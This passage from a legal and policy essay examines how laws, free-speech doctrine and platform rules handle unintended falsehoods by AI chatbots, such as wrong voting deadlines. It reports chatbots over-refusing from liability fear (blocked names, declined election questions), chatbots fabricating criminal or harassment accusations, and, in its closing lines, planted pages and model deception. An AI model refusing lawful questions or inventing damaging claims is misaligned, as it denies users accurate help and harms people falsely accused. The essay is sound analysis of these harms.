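Under section 8, it is a crime to make or alter a bot "with the intention of" communicating a false statement of fact. The Act defines a bot as a computer program for running automated tasks, which is broad enough to include a chatbot. The chatbot's developer is still not liable under section 8, because the developer intends it to give correct answers.

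Section 7 sets a lower standard. It applies to a person who acts to communicate a statement "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is false and likely to cause one of several listed harms, such as influencing the outcome of an election. An individual can face five years in prison, and a company a fine of S$500,000. "Reason to believe" would cover a company that had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A company with no warning about a particular answer would probably not meet that standard, even though it knows that chatbots make mistakes.

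Correction directions under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) do not require intent or knowledge. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2024) told parliament that a minister needs only two conditions to issue one: someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister considers a correction to be in the public interest. Communicating the statement to a single user is enough. Section 11(4) allows a direction even against a person who "does not know or has no reason to believe" that the statement is false. MDDI's *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media campaigns that target Singapore* also confirms that the government can use POFMA against AI-generated falsehoods.

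POFMA does not treat a company as communicating a statement merely because it provides a search engine or a social network. OpenAI might argue that it is likewise only an intermediary, but the Act defines these services by the access they give to material "originating from third parties", and a closing time that the model generated did not come from a third party. As with the EU's hosting exemption, the argument is much stronger for the site where a user later posts a screenshot.

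A direction could require OpenAI to send a notice with the correct closing time to everyone in Singapore who had asked about polling hours. It could also require the same notice next to any similar answer in future. A stop communication direction, which also requires no fault, could order the company to stop giving the answer. This would be harder to obey, because a model may produce the same error again in different words. Failing to comply without a "reasonable excuse" is an offence, but a court might excuse a company whose filter missed an unusual phrasing.

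A busy chatbot's errors could also add up to restrictions on its website, even if nobody acted dishonestly. According to the Singapore government's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions*, the government can formally declare a website once it has carried three different falsehoods that were the subject of directions, if all three first appeared within six months. The operator must then warn its users and cannot carry paid content there.

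The weakness of correction directions is that a minister decides what is false. The recipient must first ask a minister to cancel the direction and can appeal to the High Court only after a refusal. The recipient can appeal on the ground that the statement is true, but honesty is not a ground of appeal. This arrangement is easier to accept when the statement is about polling hours than when it is about the government's own conduct. A minister also has to hear about the error, which is less likely when it appears in a private conversation, and even then does not have to issue a direction. When an MP asked why the government had issued no direction over a fabricated AI video about the prime minister in January 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that Singaporeans would recognise such stories as made up. A direction would be better suited to a believable error,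 such as one about polling hours.

The table sorts the main rules by mental element. The last column assumes that nobody had warned the company before the answer appeared.

| Law | Mental element | Sanction | Addressee | Wrong voting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 179 | Knowledge and intent to cause harm | Currently up to six months in prison, a fine, or both | Any sender, including a company, but not a recognised news publisher | Not covered |
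| Minnesota, 2023 offence | Knowledge and intent to prevent voting | Criminal conviction (gross misdemeanour) | Anyone who causes the information to be transmitted | Not covered |
| South Korea, ban | Knowledge and intent to harm or profit unjustly | Up to five times the loss for larger commercial posters | Distributors | Not covered |
| France, Article 27 | Bad faith | Fine of up to €45,000 | Anyone who publishes, spreads or reproduces the news | Not covered |
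| France, 2018 law | Deliberate spreading | Court order to stop it | Hosting companies or access providers | Not covered |
| Singapore, section 7 | Knowledge or reason to believe | Up to five years in prison for a person; a fine of up to S$500,000 for a company | Anyone who acts to communicate the statement, except intermediaries | Probably not covered |
| South Korea, ordinary damages | Negligence | Compensation | Distributors | Possibly covered, if the company was careless |
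| Singapore, correction direction | None | Duty to publish a correction; a company that refuses risks a fine of S$500,000 | Whoever communicated the statement, except intermediaries | Covered, if a minister chooses to act |

### Laws that failed over their definitions

The Canada Elections Act bans certain false statements about candidates, such as a claim that one of them has committed a crime, when the speaker intends to affect the election result. In 2018 Parliament removed the word "knowingly" from this ban. The government later argued in court that the word had been redundant, but in February 2021 an Ontario judge disagreed and struck the provision down. Without the word, the ban could punish someone who sincerely believed the statement, and the judge held that this restricted free expression too much. Parliament restored the knowledge requirement within months. Even without that requirement,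 the ban would not have applied to a chatbot that invented a candidate's conviction, since nobody would have intended to affect the election.

California's AB 2098, which took effect in January 2023, made it a disciplinary offence for doctors to give patients misinformation about COVID-19, whether or not they meant to mislead. The law defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". One federal judge refused to block the law. A month later, another blocked its enforcement against the doctors who had sued, because those doctors could not tell what the consensus was or who decided it. California repealed the law before the higher courts had settled the matter.

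In September 2024, Australia's government proposed a bill that would have required platforms to deal with both misinformation and disinformation. The bill defined misinformation as content that was "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause serious harm, for instance to the integrity of an election. Such content counted as disinformation if there was an intention to deceive. The lower house passed the bill, but opponents in the Senate argued that it would push platforms to remove legitimate opinions, and the government withdrew it in November for lack of votes.

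A law that requires intent can still be struck down. In 2010 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down, by seven votes to two, an offence of making a false communication with intent to harm the public interest, according to *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2010). One reason was that nobody could tell what "public interest" covered. The 2026 ban uses the same phrase, but it also requires the distributor to know that the information is false.

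Of these four laws, only the Canadian one was struck down mainly because it could punish an honest mistake. The others ran into trouble over what counted as false or harmful, which is a much smaller problem for voting deadlines. An official page can settle when registration closes, but not the scientific consensus on a new disease. A narrow rule about election dates and procedures could therefore omit an intent requirement more safely than a general misinformation law could. A criminal penalty for an honest mistake would still face the objection that defeated the Canadian law.

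### When a company leaves a known error in place

Companies sometimes learn that an answer is wrong while their chatbot is still giving it. In 2024 Grok gave out false deadlines for changing the names on the ballot, which implied that Kamala Harris could not replace President Biden as a candidate in nine states. That August, five secretaries of state, led by Minnesota's Steve Simon, wrote to Elon Musk and asked him to have Grok refer voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Later that month X began directing election questions to Vote.gov, a federal site.

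The officials could do little more than make a polite request. Minnesota's offence was of little use because nobody had shown that X intended to keep people from voting. The false answers were also about candidates' names rather than when or how to vote.

Asking a company to correct its chatbot's errors does not always work. In the autumn of 2023, the research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates. The researchers told Microsoft, which promised to address the problems, but they found little improvement when they took another sample a month later.

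Companies get similar warnings from the 2026 tests by de la Fuente and colleagues. Suppose an employee at one of these companies read in September that the company's model was still giving Arizona voters the old five-business-day rule, confirmed the error, and left the fix for a December update, after the election. Suppose also that the law treats the employee's knowledge as the company's, which it does not always do. Would the company then be committing an offence that requires knowledge?

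This depends first on how often the chatbot gets the answer wrong. If it gives the old rule nearly every time, the company knows in any ordinary sense that the next answer will be false. If it gives the old rule 2 percent of the time and 1,000 people ask, about 20 will be misled, and the company can be almost certain that someone will be. But the company knows only that each individual answer is probably true. Giving those answers anyway could be reckless. Section 179 of the British law does not cover recklessness, although Parliament included it two sections later in the offence of sending threats. Even Singapore's "reason to believe" standard does not seem to be met when the answer is right 98 times out of 100. A complaint therefore brings a company within the knowledge-based laws mainly when the error is consistent.

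Even if the error is consistent, most of the offences require an aim that the company does not have. It may know that some voters will be misled, but it keeps the chatbot running to answer millions of other questions. Under laws like Minnesota's, a prosecutor would have to show that the company intended to stop people voting, and delay or indifference would not be enough.

False safety advice is a harder case under British law because the harm is physical. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if the defendant knew that serious harm was virtually certain. A company that knows its chatbot regularly recommends mixing two cleaners that give off chlorine when combined might be in that position. Section 179 does not require it to have had a particular victim in mind. The Act dates the offence from when the sender first sends a message, so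 a newspaper that learns of an error after publication has not committed it. A chatbot sends a new message with every answer, so the timing would not protect the company.

Two other provisions could still protect the company. Under section 182(4), the provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone sends a message does not count as the sender. Parliament presumably meant this for companies that carry other people's messages, but the wording is not limited to them. Section 179 applies to acts abroad only if the person is habitually resident in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or the company is incorporated there. An American developer that runs its chatbot from the United States could therefore fall outside section 179, even though the section would still apply to a British retailer that put the same chatbot on its website.

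A complaint could make more difference in France. If OpenAI knew about the 31 December date and left it in place, a judge might well call any further spreading deliberate, the condition that was not met in the Lyon case. Even then, the judge might not be able to order OpenAI to act, because these orders go to hosting companies and access providers, and OpenAI is arguably neither when its own model writes the answer.

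Singapore's section 7 best fits an error the company knows about, because it does not require intent to harm. Once officials had sent OpenAI the correct closing time, the company would have reason to believe that the old answer was false. Its lawyers could still argue that it runs the chatbot "in order to communicate" answers in general, not this particular one. They could also argue that a few misled voters are not likely to influence an election's outcome. The second argument gets weaker as more people receive the answer, especially in a close constituency.

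In South Korea, a complaint would not establish the harmful aim that the ban requires, but it would make negligence much easier to prove. According to Shin & Kim, the regulator can impose a surcharge of up to 1 billion won (about $660,000) on anyone who posts commercially and distributes information two or more times after a final court judgment has found it to be prohibited, so the judgment serves as the warning. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as posts.

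## Why does free-speech law protect honest mistakes, and does that cover machines?

Many legislators require knowledge or intent because constitutions leave them little choice. Courts in the United States, Canada and Europe have given two main reasons for protecting people who get their facts wrong. People who risk punishment for mistakes say less, and some of what they hold back is true. A government that punishes falsehood also has to decide what is true. Both reasons come from cases about human speakers, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a company whose chatbot gives a wrong date.

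### Protecting some falsehood to protect the truth

In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. It stated that King's opponents had arrested him seven times, when the true number was four, and that police had "ringed" a college campus in Montgomery, Alabama, when they had only deployed near it. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not mention him. Under Alabama law the jury could presume that he had suffered harm, and the newspaper could defend its factual statements only by proving them true in every detail. The jury awarded him $500,000.

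In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the libel award against the newspaper, reasoning that mistakes are inevitable in free debate. A critic who has to guarantee every fact will also hold back true statements, because he may be unable to prove them in court or afford to try. The Court compared him to a bookseller who is criminally liable for obscene books he has not read. That bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. A public official suing for libel therefore has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The *Times* had failed to check the advertisement at issue against articles in its own files, but the Court considered this negligence at most.

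Private people need to prove less than public figures. A magazine falsely described Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a communist with a criminal record. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that someone like him has not sought public attention and has fewer chances to answer back in the media. It let states hold publishers liable to private people for negligence, but not without any fault. Someone who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, but not punitive damages. The Court saw "no constitutional value in false statements of fact" and protected honest errors only because punishing them would also discourage valuable true statements.

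*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a member of a California water board who lied about having won the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. Six of the nine justices found the law against such lies unconstitutional. Four of the six refused to treat all false speech as unprotected, and wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true" (quoted in Henricksen, *The Price of Disinformation*, 2025). The government can still punish lies that cause a recognised legal harm, such as fraud and defamation. Since even a pointless lie has some protection, a general ban on honest mistakes would be even harder to defend.

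Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *R v. Zundel* (1992). Ernst Zündel had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and a jury convicted him of wilfully publishing a statement that he knew was false and that was likely to injure a public interest. The Court struck down the offence 4–3, mainly because "public interest" could mean almost anything. The majority also doubted that the knowledge requirement protected sincere speakers. The trial judge had told the jurors to accept the Holocaust as a fact, so they could infer that Zündel knew he was lying. If a court infers knowledge from falsity, the requirement gives little protection to an honest person with an absurd belief.

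European law is more flexible. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information", but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a candidate's lawyer had received a suspended prison sentence because, days before an election, he passed around a few copies of a forged newspaper announcing the president's death. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because nobody had proved that he meant to deceive voters. In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet. The same court objected to the size of the damages and the lack of legal aid, but accepted that libel defendants may have to prove their statements are true. In Europe, then, an honest mistake counts heavily against a prison sentence but does not always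 prevent a civil claim.

### Whose freedom is at stake?

When a person makes a mistake, free-speech law protects at least the speaker and the listener. A chatbot's answer has no human speaker in the ordinary sense. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that courts should protect AI output, but they accept that models "have no self to express". A penalty for the wrong Nevada deadline would therefore avoid the Canadian election law's problem of punishing people for sincere beliefs.

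The company is a better candidate. Volokh and colleagues compare it to a newspaper publisher, because it selects the training sources and uses human feedback to steer the model towards reliable answers. But they acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the model generates text that nobody at the company wrote, predicted or even saw. At a congressional briefing transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of a developer's design choices are expressive but many are not. A decision to make a chatbot blunt or funny is plausibly expressive, but the company did not choose to express a wrong deadline and would disown the answer at once.

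However, the bookseller argument does not require the company to hold any view. The bookseller in the Court's example had not read the book and might have hated it. The Court worried that fear of liability would lead him to stock fewer books. A chatbot company is in much the same position, since it cannot check every answer in advance and can respond to legal risk by giving fewer answers.

The public loses if that happens, so Volokh and colleagues think the listener's interest is the strongest ground for protection. American courts have long protected people's right to receive information from sources that may have no constitutional rights of their own. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. People are also free to read long-dead authors such as Aristotle. Volokh and colleagues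 add that users have a right to use chatbots as tools for their own speech, much as they use cameras.

The worry about the government deciding what is true also applies to AI output, because losing an answer matters to readers even if no human wrote it. Barthold (2026) warns in *AI and the First Amendment* that if AI output had no protection, the government could forbid chatbots to discuss immigration enforcement or Gaza, or dictate what they say about slavery.

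The argument that rebuttal can correct falsehoods applies less well to chatbots. The justices in *Alvarez* expected other people to expose a public lie, and the Court in *Gertz* called rebuttal a victim's first remedy. But a chatbot gives its answer to one person in private. The councillor in the second test case may never learn that a chatbot has invented a fraud conviction for him, and his friends cannot contradict an accusation they have not seen.

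### The case against protection

In the leading article against protecting AI output as speech, Salib (2024) argues that no one with constitutional rights communicates through it, because the model has no such rights and neither its developer nor its user is using it to convey that particular message. He worries that if every output were protected speech, courts might strike down safety laws meant to stop models from giving dangerous help. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) sets out a related argument, that text produced from probabilities, without any intent to communicate, is not speech.

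The remaining argument for protection is the listener's interest, which does not depend on the speaker's intent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that a falling tree does not become a speaker just because someone hears it crash. The comparison is weak because companies build chatbots to produce sentences that people can understand and use. Banning chatbots from criticising the president would restrict what readers can learn.

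Listeners' rights give much less reason to protect false statements, though. The Nevada resident wanted the correct deadline, and a wrong answer was worse than none. The Supreme Court protects advertising largely for the sake of consumers, and it does not protect misleading advertising. Volokh and colleagues answer that advertising gets weaker protection for other reasons: advertisers can easily verify their claims, and they will keep advertising even when regulated because it is profitable. They doubt that most AI output is like this. But a registration deadline is easy to verify, and a company that sells subscriptions has a strong reason to keep providing answers.

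American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech "at this stage", but let the company rely on its users' right to receive it, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported. The case later settled. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticised the order for departing from the tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Another court may soon have to decide. A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) expects and regrets that current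 doctrine will protect AI-generated content, because judges now give more weight to companies' editorial control than to the democratic purposes of free speech.

Constitutional protection would not make companies immune, because protected speech is still subject to defamation law, as Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*. If courts protect chatbot answers, the councillor would probably have to prove actual malice under *Sullivan*, because he holds public office and a fraud conviction bears on his fitness for it. That is very hard when nobody at the company knew of the answer. A private person accused of the same crime would probably need to prove only negligence, as in *Gertz*. If courts do not protect chatbot answers, a state could make the company pay in both cases, however careful it had been.

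Free-speech law gives less protection to speech about private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt, because a teenage employee had mistaken a former worker's bankruptcy for the firm's own. The Supreme Court upheld punitive damages without proof of actual malice. A chatbot's answer about a small business is more like a confidential report to a few customers than a newspaper advertisement.

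### Would liability make chatbots refuse useful questions?

The chilling-effect argument depends on a mismatch between who gains from an answer and who pays for a mistake. Suppose that a company earns $b$ from an answer that is worth $v$ to the user. The answer is wrong with probability $p$, and a wrong answer causes a loss $L$, which the company has to pay. If the company looks only at its own profit, it refuses a useful question whenever

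$$b < pL < v.$$

If a chatbot's answer earns the company 1 cent and is worth a dollar to the user, but one answer in 1,000 causes a loss of $100, the expected loss is 10 cents per answer. A company that has to pay for that loss will refuse to answer, although the answer is worth ten times the expected harm. But the company can also make the answer more accurate. If connecting the chatbot to an official source cuts the error rate to one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a cent, and answering is profitable again. This calculation also leaves out the customers the company loses if its chatbot keeps declining to help.

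AI companies do sometimes make their chatbots refuse too much, but often for reasons unrelated to liability for falsehoods. ChatGPT and Gemini once declined to give examples of the comedian Lenny Bruce's boundary-pushing material, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They were avoiding offensive language. Google stopped Gemini from answering many election questions in 2024, although no court had made a developer pay for a wrong answer about voting. By 2026 Google was using official deadlines from Democracy Works in its AI answers, so caution about elections can also lead to better information.

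A stronger example of a chilling effect emerged in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was the law professor Jonathan Turley. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) recounts how a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a fabricated news story. OpenAI did not explain each filter, but legal risk is the most likely reason for these two. The filters also blocked true information about both men and about anyone who shared their names. This is very close to what the Supreme Court feared the bookseller would do.

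Some refusals are useful because they prevent false answers. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older model almost never declined to answer, and it got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong. The newer one declined 52 percent, and it got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. Most of the lost answers would therefore have been false. Nobody seems to have measured how models' refusals change when a country makes companies liable, so the size of the chilling effect remains a guess.

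Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, because either could give developers poor incentives. They want the law to reward specific improvements, which could include teaching a model not to answer when it does not know. In principle, a negligence rule does this better than strict liability, because a company that has taken reasonable precautions can let its model answer without paying for the errors that remain. This advantage shrinks if companies cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable.

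### Punishment, correction, takedown and compensation

The legal consequence of a mistake matters as much as the fault requirement. Punishment is the hardest consequence to justify for an unintended falsehood, because nobody meant to deceive. A fine far above the loss the falsehood caused also gives an AI company a reason to have its system refuse questions it would usually answer correctly.

A correction adds information and leaves the chatbot free to answer. Singapore's correction directions work this way, and they serve listeners' interests directly, provided the official version is true. They would still face constitutional difficulty in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because editors might cover less politics to avoid the trouble. A link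 to the official registration page is a much smaller burden than a candidate's reply, and Volokh and colleagues suggest that some disclosure duties for AI could be constitutional because they help listeners.

A platform can delete a false social media post and leave everything else in place, but a model doesn't store a falsehood as a separate item that can be deleted. Unless the company can correct the model precisely, it has to block a name or a topic, as OpenAI apparently did with Hood, which blocks true answers along with the false one. An order to remove a chatbot's falsehood can therefore restrict more lawful information than an order to correct it.

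Paying compensation lets the company keep offering its chatbot, but it is not always a mild remedy. Sullivan's award was 1,000 times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, and the Supreme Court thought that fear of such damages could inhibit critics more than fear of prosecution. Compensation limited to actual loss is less of a threat, especially when the company can estimate the loss in advance. An airline that has to honour a refund its chatbot promised knows roughly what the mistake will cost, but a developer can't easily predict what a jury will award for the damage to the councillor's reputation.

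## How do platform rules treat unintended falsehoods?

Constitutional limits on punishing honest mistakes mainly restrict governments. A social network can set stricter rules in its terms of use and remove a post that its author sincerely believed. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X all have rules on false voting information that can cover an honest mistake. But they wrote these rules for people who post, and the rules work badly when a platform's own chatbot produces the falsehood.

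### Content, behaviour and intent

Some rules depend only on a post's content and the harm it could do. Meta's *Misinformation* policy, whose latest listed revision is from April 2025, provides for removing false claims about the "dates, locations, times and methods" for voting or voter registration. It defines misinformation as a claim that an authoritative third party has found to be false, so the poster's belief is irrelevant. TikTok is more explicit about intent. When it removed a video in May 2026, it explained that it bans seriously harmful misinformation "no matter the intent of the person posting it" (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). TikTok's guidelines changed again on 24 September 2026, but the changes that ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines* lists concern the sale of regulated goods.

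YouTube and X have rules based on intent and rules based on likely harm. As of March 2026, YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* banned content "aiming to mislead voters" about voting procedures and false claims that "could materially discourage voting". The second ban does not require intent, and the listed examples include telling viewers an incorrect voting date. X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) covers content that aims to discourage people from taking part and content that "may confuse people" about how, when or where to do so. A wrong registration deadline posted in good faith could therefore break the rules of all four platforms.

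Other rules concern behaviour, so even a true post can break them. X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids running several accounts that boost the same content, buying likes, or flooding others with unsolicited replies. These rules apply to organised campaigns, but not to someone who posts one chatbot answer from a personal account.

Intent matters most in rules on false identities and doctored media. X bans invented profiles used "for the purpose of deceiving others", and TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) treated a fake persona as impersonation only if there was a "demonstrated intent to mislead". Rules on doctored media also tend to leave out text. EU DisinfoLab (2023) found that platforms' misinformation policies often overlooked AI-generated text and referred mainly to images and video. Meta's disclosure rule still covers only photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, so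 a user can post a chatbot's written answer without a label.

The harm-based rules also cover only certain kinds of harm. They suit the wrong voting deadline well. The advice to mix two household cleaners could come under Meta's rule on physical harm, but only if Meta's expert partners decide that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent injury. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* would probably not cover the advice, because the policy concerns preventing and treating illness. The rules are even less likely to cover the councillor's invented conviction or the airline's imaginary refund. TikTok's 2023 rules expressly excluded reputational and commercial harm, and Meta's list of misinformation it removes has no category for either. The councillor would have to rely on harassment rules or defamation law.

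### Why platforms avoid judging intent

The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, published *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio, 2024), which compared EU definitions with the platform policies in force that spring. Unlike the EU, the large platforms mostly used the word "misinformation" and ignored intent. Only Microsoft and Clubhouse, an audio app, used the word "disinformation" in their policies. Clubhouse did not define it, and Microsoft used it in its advertising rules.

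One reason platforms disregard intent is that it is harder to check than accuracy. A moderator can compare a voter registration date with an official website in a minute, but finding out whether a stranger believed the date could take an investigation. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio report that TikTok also argued that intent should not matter because the harm is "the same either way". This argument is persuasive for voting deadlines, because an honest poster loses little when a platform removes a wrong date and would probably want it gone.

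Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio nevertheless think that platforms which ignore intent will inevitably protect free expression too little. They also warn that a platform that calls everything misinformation can more easily justify leaving a deliberate campaign alone. They suggest looking for outward signs of intent, such as fake accounts, coordination or repeated falsehoods. TrustLab, a company that assessed the EU's code on disinformation, used such signs. It examined up to 15 of a user's posts and labelled the user a "disinformation actor" if at least three contained false or misleading content. More than 5,000 followers or frequent posts on one topic could raise the rating if a second reviewer agreed.

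These signs become unreliable when a chatbot posts. Grok has an account on X with a very large following, and in 2024 the chatbot repeated the same false ballot deadlines for ten days. An account that posted errors at that rate would easily meet TrustLab's test, although nobody meant to deceive anyone. Repetition suggests a motive in a human, but a model repeats an error because it runs the same calculation each time.

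Wikipedia instead requires contributors to support statements with reliable published sources, so an editor can remove an unsupported claim without deciding what its author believed or whether the claim is harmful. This rule would catch many hallucinations, but on social media it would also exclude much of what people post, since few users cite sources.

### What wrongful removals cost

A harm-based rule can be unfair in two ways. The platform may remove a true post, or it may correctly remove a false one but penalise someone who made an honest mistake.

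Even an accurate filter removes many true posts when false ones are rare. Suppose people publish a million posts about voter registration and 1 percent are false. A filter that catches 95 percent of the false posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the true ones would remove 9,500 false posts and 9,900 true ones. Real error rates are hard to find, but Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate covered all its rules, not only those on misinformation.

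Automation makes such errors harder to avoid, because a filter may miss context. TikTok (2025) announced that automated systems identify and take down more than 85 percent of the content it removes for breaking its rules. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the United States, states that misinformation needs specialised moderators who can consult a database of fact-checked claims. Yet the European removal in May 2026 was fully automated and happened on the day the user posted the video. The database also helps only with claims that someone has already checked, so it will contain nothing about a councillor's conviction that a chatbot has just invented.

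Platforms can reduce the second kind of unfairness by making penalties gradual. YouTube usually gives a first offender a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course and does not break the same rule again. Later violations can lead to strikes, and three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. Warnings let a platform take knowledge into account without investigating what the user was thinking, because a user who posts the same false date after a warning can no longer plead ignorance. It seems sensible to base removal on harm and the penalty on what the user did after a warning.

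### Changes since the 2024 comparison

Platforms have become more reluctant to intervene since 2024, though their rules on voting dates have largely survived. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. By April, Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* (2025) described Community Notes as the American system. Volunteers write explanatory notes, and a note appears on a post if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Meta still works with independent fact-checkers in some other countries. The change affects falsehoods that Meta would leave online anyway, and its policy of removing false voting dates also applies in the United States.

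YouTube has retired its separate COVID-19 rules. It also reportedly told moderators to favour keeping a video online when free expression and the risk of harm conflict, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube allegedly allows more harmful misinformation amid internal policy shift*. Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* describes how X replaced detailed examples in its election rules with broad categories, which give users less guidance on what X will remove.

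In Europe, the difference between the EU's wording and the platforms' matters less now that auditors check compliance with the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which also covers honest mistakes. The signatories listed in *The Code* include Meta, Google and TikTok but not X.

### A good-faith post on Facebook

Suppose the Lyon voter's brother believes ChatGPT's answer and posts on Facebook, at the end of January 2027, that registration closed on 31 December. He wants to save his friends a wasted trip to the town hall. Several things can happen to the post:

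1. *Detection.* Meta's software flags the post, or a friend who knows the new rule reports it.
2. *Review.* A moderator or an automated system compares the date with the official one. The brother's good intentions make no difference.
3. *Removal.* Meta takes the post down, because it is likely to keep people from registering. If he repeatedly shares such claims, Meta may also show his posts to fewer people.
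4. *Appeal.* The DSA entitles him to an explanation and an internal complaint. He can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind Meta.

He would have a better case if he had posted a screenshot of the answer to warn friends that ChatGPT was wrong. YouTube expressly allows exceptions when a video condemns or disputes misinformation. But software that reads only the text in the image may remove the warning along with the error.

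Meta is unlikely to face a penalty for missing this one post. Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine Meta for failing to deal with such errors across its service. It can also fine Meta for failing to apply its own terms diligently and proportionately, for example by removing too much content.

### The same answer from Meta's assistant

Suppose the brother asks Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, and it gives him the same wrong date. Meta's *Community Standards* apply to all types of content, "including AI-generated content". But most of the steps that followed his post have no equivalent here. His friends cannot report an answer they have not seen, volunteers cannot attach a note to it, fact-checkers concentrate on viral posts, and Meta has no user to warn or suspend.

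The brother can mark the answer as bad, and Meta can change the model, block the topic or connect it to an official source. Those steps could work better than deleting posts because they would protect everyone who asks later. But they are product decisions, and the moderation rules give him no right to a correction. If he copies the answer into a post, Meta can remove the post and count it against him, while the assistant keeps giving others the same date.

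Grok's public replies on X are an intermediate case. Other users can report them and add Community Notes. X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, which Musk attributed to a mistake. But suspending the account would not stop Grok from giving the same false answer in private chats, because the account only publishes what the model generates.

The European Commission is the authority most likely to sanction a platform over its AI assistant, under the same systemic-risk duties that cover users' posts. It would have to show that the assistant is part of the designated service and that the company did too little about a foreseeable problem. The United States has no comparable regulator overseeing how platforms handle false information about voting, so enforcement there depends mostly on the companies themselves and on private lawsuits.

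### What AI companies ask of users and promise in return

AI companies also publish usage policies, which mostly restrict what customers do with a model. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans misleading claims about democratic processes made "in order to deceive". OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. The voter in Lyon broke neither policy by asking when registration closed, and neither policy penalises the company when its model gets the date wrong.

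Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 comes closer to regulating accuracy. A business that uses Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice must have a qualified professional review the advice first, and must disclose that it used AI. This review could catch an unintended falsehood, but the duty falls on the business, and people who ask Claude directly get no review.

Terms of use often make the user responsible for accuracy. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 warned that output might be wrong and required users to evaluate it before using or sharing it. On a literal reading, the voter broke these terms by relying on the deadline without checking it. Consumer law may prevent a company from using such a clause to escape liability, but the clause shows that the company promised little about accuracy.

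Companies' broader commitments rarely fill this gap. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, models should avoid factual errors and express uncertainty, but the Spec is a design target that a user could hardly enforce as a contract. In February 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, X and other companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It covered false information about when and how to vote, but only in AI-generated audio, video and images, so it did not cover a chatbot's written answers.

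A specific claim about accuracy can have legal consequences. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that such figures were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. In September 2024 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about its accuracy measures. The case concerned the advertising, so the attorney general did not have to show that anyone intended any particular summary to be false. A company can avoid this kind of case by improving its product or by not publishing an error rate.

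## Can the missing intent be found elsewhere in the chain?

A rule that requires intent can still apply to a chatbot's falsehood if someone behind the answer meant to deceive. That person might be the writer of a web page the chatbot drew on, an employee who changed its instructions, or the user. Some researchers think the model itself can deceive. If nobody in the chain had the required intent, a court can ask what the company running the model knew, or apply a standard that does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

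### Pages planted for chatbots to repeat

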